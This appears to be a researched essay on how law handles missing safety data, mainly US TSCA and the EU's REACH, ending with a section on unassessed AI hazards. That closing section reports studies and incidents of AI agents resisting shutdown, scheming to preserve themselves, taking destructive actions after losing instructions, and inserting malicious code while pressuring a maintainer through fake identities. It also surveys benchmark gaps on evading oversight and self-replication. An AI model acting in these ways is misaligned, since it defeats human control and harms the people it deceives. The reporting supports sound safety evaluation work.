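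The American legal scholar Mary Lyndon argued in 1989 that the market would not solve this problem. Buyers can rarely tell a safer chemical from a more dangerous one, so companies compete on price and performance instead. Information about toxicity is also a public good: once one company publishes a test, its rivals can use the result for free. In the example, customers would have to pay about 26% more for a tested product before testing became worthwhile. Even then, a rival that made the same chemical could cite the test and charge the higher price without having paid for the testing.

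In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wendy Wagner argues that US liability law makes the problem worse. People who develop cancer and sue a manufacturer have to show that its product caused their illness, which they usually can't do if nobody has studied the product. A company that studies its product may produce the evidence these plaintiffs need, and reassuring results don't reliably protect it from lawsuits.

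In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) extends the argument to regulation, noting that a company that reports a harmful effect is more likely to be fined and restricted than thanked. TSCA had this problem too. The GAO explains that a company had to tell the EPA immediately if it learned of a substantial risk, but generally had no duty to report a test that found a chemical harmless. Testing could therefore get a company into trouble, and the EPA missed negative results that would have helped it improve its models.

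Wagner recognises an exception for harm that appears immediately or is a rare illness with one known cause. Victims can trace such harm much more easily. To see how this changes the example, suppose the product has a 10% chance of being hazardous, the test has a power of 80%, and a hazardous product would do 200 units of damage. The table shows the company's expected profit if the courts make it pay for the share of the damage that victims can trace.

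| Rule | Company doesn't test | Company tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untested sales allowed, no liability | 10 | 7.75 |
| Untested sales allowed, victims trace 5% of the damage | 9 | 7.55 |
| Untested sales allowed, victims trace 90% of the damage | −8 | 4.15 |
| Untested sales forbidden, no liability | 0 | 7.75 |

Liability gives a company little reason to test a chemical when victims can trace only 5% of the damage to it, as might happen with a common cancer that appears decades later. If they can trace 90%, testing is clearly the better choice for the company, even though the law allows it to sell the chemical untested. This fits what Roe and colleagues found in 1997: nearly all the sampled chemicals had a test for immediate effects, but fewer than half had a long-term test. However, short-term tests are also much cheaper, so liability may not be the main reason for the difference.

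Wagner also accepts that no legal rule could produce some of the missing information. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, researchers would need to expose three million animals (by the rule of three) and keep another three million for comparison. She objects to ignorance that an ordinary set of tests could have prevented.

The evidence that companies deliberately choose ignorance is fairly indirect. Wagner treats the shortage of tests as confirmation, but there would also be a shortage if companies saw no reason to spend the money. The High Production Volume Challenge showed that companies already had test results for many of their chemicals. The model also leaves out reasons to test voluntarily, such as demands from large customers or the wish to discover a problem before building a factory. Still, the companies' motive doesn't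 matter much for the choice of a default, because whether they are avoiding bad news or saving money, they have little reason to test without a legal incentive.

### Penalty defaults

A penalty default is a rule deliberately set against the better-informed party, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in a 1989 article about contracts. They used an English case from 1854 in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, leaving the mill idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the mill its lost profits, because nobody had made clear to the carrier that a delay would stop the mill. This rule gives customers with an unusual amount at stake a reason to say so in advance.

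Applegate and Baer list penalty defaults among their remedies for missing chemical data. One example is a ban on selling untested products, but a milder penalty can also work. In the example without liability, the company loses 2.25 units by testing, so it will test if the penalty for not testing is larger than that. Roe and colleagues suggested such penalties in 1997. If a chemical lacked basic screening data, the law could cancel the company's trade-secret claims for it, or treat it as a new chemical even if it had been on sale for decades.

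California took a similar approach in 1986, when voters approved Proposition 65. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a chemical already known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business is exempt if it shows that the exposure is below a certain level of risk. If the science is unclear, it must give the warning.

Roe explains that companies therefore wanted the state to define safe levels, and helped it do so. California set levels for 282 chemicals in less than five years, and as of 2002 no company had challenged any of them in court. Under a similar part of federal air-pollution law, the EPA had produced seven standards in 20 years. Roe was the main author of Proposition 65, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

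Proposition 65 gives companies a reason to help work out how much of a known carcinogen is safe, but also a reason not to test unassessed chemicals. A business has no duty to warn anyone about a chemical that nobody has tested for cancer, and a test could create that duty.

Another problem with penalty defaults is that some products don't earn enough to pay for a test. If a product earns only 1 unit, testing is worth 0.875 − 1, or −0.125, so the company will abandon the product even though it is probably harmless. Companies withdrew some notices when the EPA asked for tests, which suggests that this happens. Abandoning a product is a loss if it would have replaced something more dangerous.

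A company that has to test also has a reason to choose a weak test. If the test flags 5% of carcinogens and 5% of harmless chemicals, the company's expected profit rises from 7.75 to 8.5, but the result gives no information about whether a chemical is carcinogenic. The regulator therefore has to specify the test, or at least its statistical power.

The threat must also be believable. Companies would have known that no government would take 62,000 untested chemicals off the market on the same day. A penalty default for existing products probably has to come into force in stages, as the EU's did under REACH. A penalty also cannot make companies provide information about a hazard nobody has thought of, unless the law happens to require a test that would detect it.

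### The 2016 reform

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because 90 days have passed. The EPA must first make one of three findings:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA must then restrict or ban it.
- The EPA lacks enough information to judge, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure will be substantial. The EPA must then impose whatever safeguards are needed, and can require tests.
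- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The company can go ahead.

A lack of information about a new chemical now leads to safeguards instead of automatic approval, so the default is precautionary. But companies still don't have to submit a minimum set of tests with their notices. The EPA can clear a chemical using models and read-across (data from similar chemicals), much as it did before.

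Existing chemicals can still be sold without evidence of safety while they await review. But the EPA has more power over them than it used to. It can order tests it needs for a review without first showing that the chemical might be dangerous. It must judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. In 2024 it used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States.

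The EPA must also have at least 20 evaluations of existing chemicals under way at any time, and each should take about three years. Around 42,000 chemicals are in active commerce, so at this minimum pace the agency would need about 6,300 years to evaluate them all. Most may never need a full evaluation, but finding out which ones do requires data.

The EPA made little use of its new testing power in its first ten evaluations. It has since ordered more tests, including some on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals. Companies can challenge these orders in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court cancelled an order to test the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane on birds, ruling that the agency had not justified it properly.

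### The backlog and its critics

Reviews of new chemicals have become slow. The GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than one in ten within the 90 days the law allows. In May 2025 the EPA said about 500 new chemicals had been under review past the legal limit.

*Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), by the chemicals law firm Bergeson & Campbell, quotes a Senate committee's complaint that the review process for new chemicals is "both uncertain and costly" and discourages new products. More staff might help, but hiring them takes money, and companies' fees cover only about a quarter of the new chemicals programme's cost, according to the firm's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026).

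Other critics think the reviews are too lenient. EPA scientists complained that managers had pressed them to play down the risks of new chemicals, and in 2024 the agency's inspector general found that managers had retaliated against some of them. In August 2026 two campaign groups sued the EPA over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). These complaints are compatible with the industry's, because an agency that has to make a finding on every chemical, often without test data, can be both slow and wrong.

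### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to change how it evaluates existing chemicals. It would decide separately whether each use of a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, instead of reaching one conclusion about the chemical as a whole.

Congress then considered changing the Act itself. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) compares two draft bills from early 2026. A House committee's draft would give the EPA more explicit directions for evaluating and managing the risks of existing chemicals. A Senate committee's draft is more modest and is mostly meant to speed up reviews of new chemicals.

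The main dispute over the Senate draft is whether it would let chemicals avoid review. Freedhoff (2026), who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified that some provisions could apparently allow new chemicals into commerce without a full safety review. Bob Sussman, another former EPA official, objected that the draft would create several new ways to exempt chemicals (Inside TSCA, *Senate TSCA Draft Expands New Chemical Review Waivers, Sussman Says*, 2026). Exemptions could be sensible for chemicals that closely resemble well-tested ones. But if they also covered chemicals that the EPA had no time to examine, they would partly restore the old rule that a company could go ahead when the agency did nothing.

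Congress put off the amendments as the November elections approached. In September it extended the EPA's authority to collect fees, but only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). After Democrats won both houses, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest of the Act alone (2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

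## How REACH's "no data, no market" rule works

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires a company to submit data on a substance before selling it, so regulators don't need grounds for suspicion to get the first study. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make a substance in the EU or put it on the market unless they have registered it, where the regulation requires registration.

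To register a substance, a company sends ECHA a registration dossier containing hazard and use data. The company can register the substance even if the dossier shows that it causes cancer, because access to the market depends on whether the company has submitted the data. Other parts of the law cover what to do about a hazard.

### How the requirements rise with tonnage

A company that invents a solvent and makes it in Belgium doesn't have to register it until it makes one tonne a year. The threshold applies to each manufacturer or importer separately, so ten importers who each bring in 0.9 tonnes can put 9 tonnes on the market without a registration dossier.

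As production grows, the company has to supply more data. The table lists the main tests that each level adds.

| Tonnes per year | Main tests added | What the company needs in order to register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term poisoning, effects on water fleas and algae | Results |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for harm to reproduction, further tests for genetic damage, short-term effects on fish | Results |
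| 100 | A 90-day animal study, harm to unborn animals, long-term effects on aquatic life | A proposal to do the tests |
| 1,000 | Harm to unborn animals in a second species, a study of animals and their offspring | A proposal to do the tests |

From 10 tonnes, the company must also write a chemical safety report. When the company reaches a new tonnage threshold, it must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs. Under the old US law, a company could usually increase production of a new chemical without telling the EPA.

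The last column shows that "no data, no market" is not quite accurate. At 100 tonnes and above, the company can register with only a plan for the most expensive studies. ECHA then decides whether the tests should go ahead, partly to avoid needless animal experiments, and the company can sell the solvent while it waits.

REACH doesn't routinely require a two-year cancer study at any tonnage. ECHA can demand one for a substance above 1,000 tonnes if many people are exposed and earlier tests found warning signs, such as mutations or abnormal cell growth. The tests for genetic damage detect some carcinogens, but a company can meet every requirement for a substance that nobody has tested for cancer in animals.

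Tonnage is a rough substitute for exposure, which is much harder to measure in advance. But a few tonnes of a disinfectant that people inhale at home, like the Korean humidifier products, could do more harm than thousands of tonnes of a chemical that stays inside sealed pipes.

### From dossier to registration number

Companies that make the same substance normally submit most of the hazard data together. One of them, the lead registrant, files the test summaries and the proposed hazard classification for the group. Each company separately reports its own identity and uses. A company can file its own hazard data if joint filing would be disproportionately expensive or reveal commercial secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data. It has to explain why it is filing separately.

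The companies also share the cost. If the data cost €200,000 and five companies need them, each might pay €40,000. This largely solves the problem that Mary Lyndon described in US law, where one company could pay for a test and its rivals could use the result for free. Before testing on vertebrates, a company must also find out whether someone has already done the test and, if so, use those results.

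ECHA then checks that the dossier is complete. It normally has three weeks, and the regulation explicitly excludes the quality and adequacy of the data from this check. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for the company to add it and rejects the registration if the company fails to do so. Once the dossier passes, the company gets a registration number. In its early years ECHA relied heavily on software for this step, but a company could pass the automated check by entering a poor excuse for missing data in the right field. Since 2016, ECHA staff have therefore also looked at parts of the dossiers.

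If ECHA raises no objection within the three weeks, the company can start production. The old US law worked similarly, but didn't require the company to supply a set of data first.

A registration number therefore shows only that a company submitted a file with something in every required section, not that the substance was approved. A buyer who sees "REACH registered" on a drum of solvent cannot tell from those words whether the solvent is safe, or even whether any scientist outside the company has read the file.

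### How a company can leave out a test

A dossier can contain an argument in place of a test result. Article 13 of the regulation requires companies to collect data on human toxicity without testing on vertebrates whenever possible. They may use tests on cells, computer predictions, or data from similar substances (read-across). They can also leave out a test that is technically impossible or that the substance's known properties make pointless, such as a skin irritation test on a strong acid.

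Low exposure is another permitted reason for skipping tests. If the Belgian company can show that workers handle its solvent only in closed equipment, it may be able to skip the 28-day and 90-day studies and the tests for harm to reproduction, which are the most likely to reveal slow damage. Skipping them is reasonable while the equipment stays closed, but the hazard will still be unassessed if someone later finds a use for the solvent in paint.

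In 2017 ECHA looked at about 6,300 registered substances and found that companies had used an alternative to an animal study at least once for 89% of them. Read-across was the most common alternative, at 63%.

*No data, no market?* (Romano, 2018), a presentation for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, quotes the European Commission's review of REACH, which concluded that companies had followed the rule on animal tests "at the expense of hazard information". A good alternative to animal tests gives the regulator much the same information, so the loss comes from weak alternatives. Because the completeness check does not assess quality, a company can enter the market as quickly with a weak argument as with a good study.

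### Substances already on sale

Europe had the same problem with existing chemicals as the United States. From 1981, companies had to test new substances to sell them in quantity, with some requirements starting at only 10 kilograms a year. But the more than 100,000 substances already on the European list could stay on sale without tests. REACH put old and new substances under one system, which loosened the rules for small amounts of new substances and made them much stricter for old ones.

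The EU let old substances stay on the market while it waited for data. Companies that announced in 2008 that they intended to register a substance could keep selling it until one of three deadlines. The first, in 2010, covered substances above 1,000 tonnes a year and smaller amounts of some already known to be especially dangerous. The second, in 2013, covered those above 100 tonnes, and the last, in 2018, covered the rest, down to one tonne. According to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*, ECHA had by then received nearly 90,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances.

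Companies announced about 143,000 substances in 2008. Announcing a substance was free, and many companies listed ones they made in tiny amounts or not at all, so the law did not necessarily drive 120,000 of them off the market.

REACH also required less data on some of the old substances. If a company made 1 to 10 tonnes of one, it had to submit the basic toxicity tests only if the substance met certain warning criteria, such as a prediction that it might cause cancer. Otherwise, the company had to submit only physical and chemical data and any toxicity data it already had. For these substances, REACH kept something close to an evidentiary default, because the company had to look for a hazard only if there was already some sign of one.

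Governments can easily postpone the deadlines for submitting data. When Britain left the EU, it copied REACH into its own law but lost access to the data behind the EU's dossiers. Ranger (2026) reports in *EU REACH regulation* that the British government confirmed plans in December 2025 to move these deadlines from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031. In the meantime, companies can sell many substances in Britain without giving the British regulator a full dossier.

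### Exemptions

Polymers, the long-chain molecules that plastics are made of, are the largest exemption. A polymer maker doesn't have to register the polymer itself, only its building blocks. It must register a building block if that substance makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight, the total comes to at least a tonne a year, and no supplier has already registered it. The usual justification is that most polymer molecules are too large to enter living cells. This reasoning is weaker for polymers that have short chains or break down into smaller molecules.

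Intermediates, which are used up in making other chemicals, need a much shorter dossier if the company keeps them under strict control. For research and development, a company can get a five-year exemption, which ECHA may extend. The company tells ECHA who will receive the substance and can normally start two weeks later. ECHA can require that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance and that any leftover substance is collected at the end.

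The rule also has a gap for finished goods. An importer of jackets has to register a dye in the fabric only if the jackets are meant to release it, but a European dye maker has to register the same dye before selling it to a European clothing factory. Medicines, food and some other products are largely exempt from registration because other EU laws cover them.

*No data, no market* (2023), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, counts about 26,000 registered substances and says that the vast majority of the roughly 100,000 on the EU market are unregistered. Many of the rest may be exempt or sold in amounts below a tonne, so these figures don't measure how many companies break the law. They do show how much of the market the rule doesn't cover.

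### How good the dossiers are

ECHA examines the content of some dossiers after registration, which the regulation calls a compliance check. At first it had to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum to 20%. By the end of 2023 the agency had checked more than 15,000 registrations, about a fifth of the total. If data are missing, ECHA orders the company to supply them by a deadline, and the company can keep selling.

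ClientEarth's *Give bite to REACH* (2023) says that 93% of the dossiers ECHA had checked "at the last count" lacked vital hazard and exposure data. It links to ECHA's results for 2021. The figure covers only the dossiers that ECHA checked, though people sometimes repeat it as if it described all REACH dossiers. ECHA mostly picks substances that could be of concern and whose dossiers seem to have gaps, so the checked dossiers were not a random sample.

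Picking dossiers this way can make deficient ones seem much more common than they are. If half of 1,000 dossiers are deficient, and ECHA's screening leads it to check 65% of the deficient ones and 5% of the others, it will check 325 deficient dossiers and 25 good ones. The deficient share will then be 93% among the checked dossiers, compared with 50% among all dossiers.

A dossier also fails if a single item is inadequate. If each dossier had ten required items, and each item had an independent 23% chance of being inadequate, 93% of dossiers would fail even though 77% of the items would be adequate. ClientEarth is right that the failure rate is very high, but it doesn't measure how much of the required information is missing across the register.

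Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) produced better evidence for high-volume substances because it tried to examine nearly all the main dossiers above 1,000 tonnes. In its first study, from 2015, reviewers checked 1,814 dossiers using standard questions about several health and environmental requirements. They judged 58% non-compliant with at least one requirement and could confirm only one dossier as compliant with all of them. Most of the rest were too complicated for the screening to settle because the companies had given reasons for not running standard tests.

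BfR examined those arguments more closely in a second study, published in 2018, and rated about a third of the dossiers non-compliant. The method had changed, so the drop from 58% isn't a trend. A third to a little over half is probably a fairer estimate of non-compliance in the top tier than 93%. That is still a bad result, because these substances have the strictest requirements and the richest makers.

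Dossiers also go out of date. In a letter to the European Commission, the EEB and the health campaign group HEAL (2026) cite ECHA's finding that companies had not updated 54% of active registrations since 2021 and 16% for a decade. Some of these companies may have had nothing new to report. In a 2019 enforcement project described by the Food Packaging Forum, inspectors found only 18% of companies in breach of the duty to update. But 55% had no system for keeping dossiers current, so many would not have noticed when they had something to report.

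ECHA's latest five-year report, published in June 2026, is more favourable. According to EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website for industry, the report found that dossiers had improved but that many substances still await full evaluation. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* says the agency considers the system generally effective but data quality still a significant challenge.

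### Why a poor dossier can pay

National governments, not ECHA, punish companies that break the rules, and the penalties vary widely. ClientEarth reports that the maximum fine is €55 million in Belgium and less than €200,000 in some other countries.

Suppose a company can save €500,000 by submitting a weak argument instead of a study, and there is a 20% chance that ECHA checks the dossier. If it does, the company must do the study anyway and pay a €200,000 fine. The weak argument therefore costs an average of 0.2 × €700,000, or €140,000. The fine would have to exceed €2 million before doing the study at the start became cheaper. In practice the incentive to do the study is often weaker still, since a company that supplies the data when ECHA asks may pay no fine.

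Before registration, a company that submits nothing loses all its sales. REACH therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to file a dossier than to file a good one.

Imports are harder to control. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that inspectors in 29 countries made 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The checks were targeted, so the rate among all imports may be lower, but unregistered imports are a serious problem for European companies that paid for their data and compete with importers that didn't.

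### Restriction and authorisation

Once the data show a hazard, the EU has two main ways to act under REACH, and they treat missing evidence very differently.

| Procedure | Who has to make the case | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company, by filing a dossier | Sales can go ahead |
| Restriction | The authorities, by showing an unacceptable risk | The use can continue |
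| Authorisation | The company, by justifying its use | The use has to stop |

A restriction bans or limits a substance across the EU. A member state or ECHA prepares the case and must show that the risk is unacceptable. ClientEarth cites the authorities' description of this work as "highly complex and time consuming", partly because the dossiers contain so little information about how people use the substances. Between January 2011 and March 2022, the EU adopted 28 restrictions, or about 2.5 a year instead of the 11 it had expected. Only six countries regularly proposed them.

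REACH made companies responsible for producing safety data, but in most disputes about whether a substance should stay on the market, authorities still have to make the case against it. In a restriction, a company can therefore benefit from the gaps in its own dossier.

Authorisation reverses both burdens, but for far fewer substances. ECHA's list of substances of very high concern has about 250 entries, including carcinogens and chemicals that persist and build up in living things. The European Commission moves some of them to a much shorter authorisation list, each with a date after which nobody may use the substance without permission. An applicant must show that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

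The EU's courts have enforced this strictly. In 2016 the European Commission allowed a company to keep selling lead chromate pigments for certain paints, although the Commission was unsure whether alternatives were available for every use. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019. The court held that if doubts about alternatives remain after the evidence has been considered, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission cannot grant permission. A higher court upheld the ruling in 2021.

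ClientEarth cites a 2023 enforcement report in which 40% of inspected companies failed to meet their duties under the authorisation rules, and inspectors most often responded with written advice.

### Costs, animals and hazards found

In its 2018 review, the European Commission estimated that registration had cost companies roughly €2.5 billion and that the benefits to health and the environment could reach €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. The benefit estimate is much less certain because it depends on assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause and how much of it REACH prevents.

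For small companies, the total cost matters less than the cost per kilogram. Suppose two companies each pay €50,000 for the data on a substance and make €10 profit per kilogram. One that sells 9 tonnes a year recovers the money in under seven months, while one that sells 1.5 tonnes needs more than three years. The smallest firms get up to 95% off ECHA's fees, but these are often a small part of the cost, and there is no such discount on the data.

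Some companies probably gave up substances for this reason. ECHA had prepared for up to 60,000 registrations at the 2018 deadline and received about 33,000. But the forecast may have been too high, or companies may have cut production to just under a tonne, so the shortfall doesn't show how many useful products disappeared.

Companies have used more animals in tests for REACH than the roughly 2.6 million the European Commission originally forecast. In 2023, Jean Knight, Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated that toxicity studies for REACH had used about 2.9 million animals by the end of 2022, and they expected tests still to come to use another 1.3 million. The number would have been far higher without read-across and the other alternatives, so stricter rules on weak arguments would increase animal use.

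In return, the tests have found hazards that might otherwise have stayed unknown. For example, the makers of bisphenol S, the substitute for bisphenol A, ran the kind of study on rats and their offspring that REACH requires above 1,000 tonnes, and found harm to fertility. That study was part of the evidence behind ECHA's decision to list bisphenol S. Academic researchers had already warned about the chemical, but the standard study gave regulators much stronger grounds to act.

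Nobody can say exactly how many hazards the EU found *because* of Article 5, since some companies would have tested anyway.

### What industry and environmental groups want

Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, published a ten-point plan to simplify REACH in February 2025. According to pinfa, a group of flame-retardant makers, Cefic wants regulators to act on a chemical's analysed risk and not only on its hazards. The VCI, Germany's chemical industry association, says that REACH is already among the strictest chemical laws in the world and that companies need less bureaucracy. European chemical makers are also struggling with expensive energy and foreign competition.

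Cefic has a point about risk, because a hazardous substance that never leaves a sealed reactor may need little further control. But nobody can calculate a risk without data on the hazard and on how people use the substance, and the dossiers often lack both. Cefic's principle is therefore an argument for better dossiers. The complaint about foreign competition is also a stronger argument for enforcing Article 5 at the border than for weakening it.

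Environmental groups want the rule to cover more. ClientEarth asks for data on polymers, fuller testing of substances made at 1 to 10 tonnes, and tests for damage to the hormonal, nervous and immune systems. Romano proposed in 2018 that the EU withdraw registrations with non-compliant dossiers.

They also want REACH to deal with mixtures. Suppose people take in ten similar chemicals, each at half its safe dose. Each passes its own assessment, but if the effects add up, the total is five times the safe level. A mixture assessment factor of 10 would require exposure to each chemical to stay below a tenth of its safe dose. One objection is that this would also restrict chemicals that people rarely encounter together. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a more selective version that divides the acceptable total risk among substances according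 to how much each contributes.

More tests would cost more money and use more animals, and the burden would be heaviest for substances that earn little. Another, practical objection to adding requirements is that companies don't meet the existing ones. Still, the groups' argument about nerve and immune damage is hard to dismiss, because even a dossier that meets every requirement leaves a hazard unassessed if the law doesn't require a test for it.

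Withdrawing registrations seems to be the best answer to poor dossiers, provided companies first get a warning and time to fix them. Immediate withdrawal would punish a company as harshly for one bad argument as for an empty file, and it could cut off supplies to factories that depend on the substance.

### The abandoned revision

In October 2020, the European Commission announced a revision of REACH meant to address many of these problems. ClientEarth notes that the plan would allow ECHA to revoke the registration numbers of companies that had not supplied their data.

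That power has not been granted. The Commission postponed its proposal several times, and in September 2025 its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament's environment committee that there would be no proposal. Ranger quotes Roswall as saying that reopening REACH "would not be helpful" when industry needs certainty. Industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

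Environment ministers agreed on June 25 not to reopen REACH for now. Agence Europe's *European Ministers agree not to reopen REACH* reports that Germany welcomed the decision, while France wanted to expand the data that companies must supply before selling a substance, so that it covers newer concerns such as hormone disruption.

The Commission can still change REACH's technical annexes through committees of national officials, without a vote in Parliament. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) suggests that stricter data requirements for low-volume substances could be introduced this way, but that polymer registration and changes to the registration procedure appear to be ruled out. Lorusso wrote that, as of September 2026, it was still unclear which changes the Commission would pursue.

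Once a company has a registration, it is fairly unlikely to lose it. ECHA can refuse to give an incomplete dossier a registration number, and it has occasionally withdrawn a number that it should not have granted. But if a compliance check finds missing data, the company doesn't automatically lose its registration. ECHA sets a deadline for supplying the data, and if the company ignores it, the agency refers the case to national authorities. A general power to revoke registrations for missing data would probably require changing the regulation's articles, which the Commission has now ruled out for its current term.

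### Which parts of the rule worked

Companies filed REACH dossiers on more than 20,000 substances in ten years, mainly because they could not legally sell them otherwise. In the American voluntary programme, companies could decline the EPA's requests for data, and many did. REACH's staged deadlines made the threat of losing market access believable, and cost sharing made compliance affordable for more companies.

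The rule failed mainly after registration, when companies no longer faced the threat of losing their sales. ECHA issues a registration number before anyone judges the data, and a company with a poor dossier usually keeps selling while the agency asks for a better one. Authorities then have to prove an unacceptable risk using whatever data the company supplied. Suspending sales when a company misses ECHA's deadline for better data would fix much of this without requiring the agency to approve every substance in advance.

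## Which AI hazards have not been evaluated

REACH's annexes list the tests required for a substance, so an inspector can see what is missing from a dossier. AI developers have no comparable list. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks that the makers of the most capable models should assess, but it leaves the choice of tests largely to them. To find out which hazards are unassessed, researchers have had to compare lists of risks with existing tests, then check who ran those tests on which models.

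### How an AI hazard goes unassessed

Some hazards have no test, such as an AI agent losing its instructions partway through a job. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running programs or sending emails, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. During a long job, the software around it replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Agents have taken destructive actions in real use after losing instructions this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found none that tests for this hazard.

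In other cases a test exists, but nobody has run it on the model in question. In one study in the review, researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to see whether they would interfere with being shut down. xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials. A model released a month after the study has no result until someone runs the trials on it.

Testers may also have used an earlier version of the model, as in the 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, or they may have left out tools that users have. Li, Fung and colleagues describe a study of whether agents scheme, for instance by secretly acting to preserve themselves. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, so a tester who left out that tool would have reported almost no scheming.

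Finally, a hazard may not have been evaluated because nobody has thought of it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was running routine tests of hacking ability on agents built from Anthropic and OpenAI models. According to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), the institute found that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. By late September, UK AISI had published results from a new evaluation of similar behaviour. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software that other programs rely on more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two months or so between the accidental discovery and the test is very short by the standards of chemical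 regulation, but the discovery depended on the agents doing this while someone was watching.

### What general benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks with the 22 capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the questions, after checking on a sample of 597 that it agreed well with human experts. The table gives the number of questions for some of the risks.

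| Risk on the EU's list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

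On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination. The shares for different risks add up to more than 100% because one question could count towards several risks.

Even when a hazard has many test questions, they may not measure it well. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and the study counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. For loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system, Prandi and colleagues found 844 relevant questions, of which 813 concerned misalignment with human intentions. Most of those 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them correctly and still resist being shut down.

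The main limit of the study is its choice of benchmarks. Most of the six measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they are a poor place to look for evidence about self-replication. Prandi and colleagues chose them mainly because AI companies cite them in public reports. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. Their survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a benchmark called SecureBio, but the six do not include it or RepliBench, a set of 86 self-replication tasks published four months earlier.

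The zeros mean that a high score on a familiar public benchmark is almost no evidence about these hazards, although someone may still have tested for them.

### What specialised tests cover

The 40 benchmarks in the 2026 review were all designed to test the safety of agents. Six focus on autonomy and control, including self-replication, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. Nine focus on harm that arises when several agents interact, and seven on tampering with an agent's memory. None focuses on robustness, though seven touch on it. A robustness test might check whether an agent acts on information it has made up, or whether a small early mistake grows over a long task.

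These counts overstate the coverage because many of the benchmarks test agents in similarly restricted conditions. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated or limited tools, and only one uses live systems. In 26, the agent has only a fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure only unsafe behaviour, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

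Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10, no better than chance, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, but a developer whose model ranks well on one of them still can't use that as evidence about the others.

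Results on a single benchmark can also depend on how testers word the questions. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items cover the four main risks in the EU's code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The researchers gave each model every item in several forms, including rewordings and a realistic work scenario. When they counted only the worst answer to each item instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

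Part of that fall is automatic, because a model with a 90% chance of answering safely each time will answer all five versions of an item safely only 59% of the time, if its answers are independent. The worst answer is still more relevant to deliberate misuse, since someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing the request.

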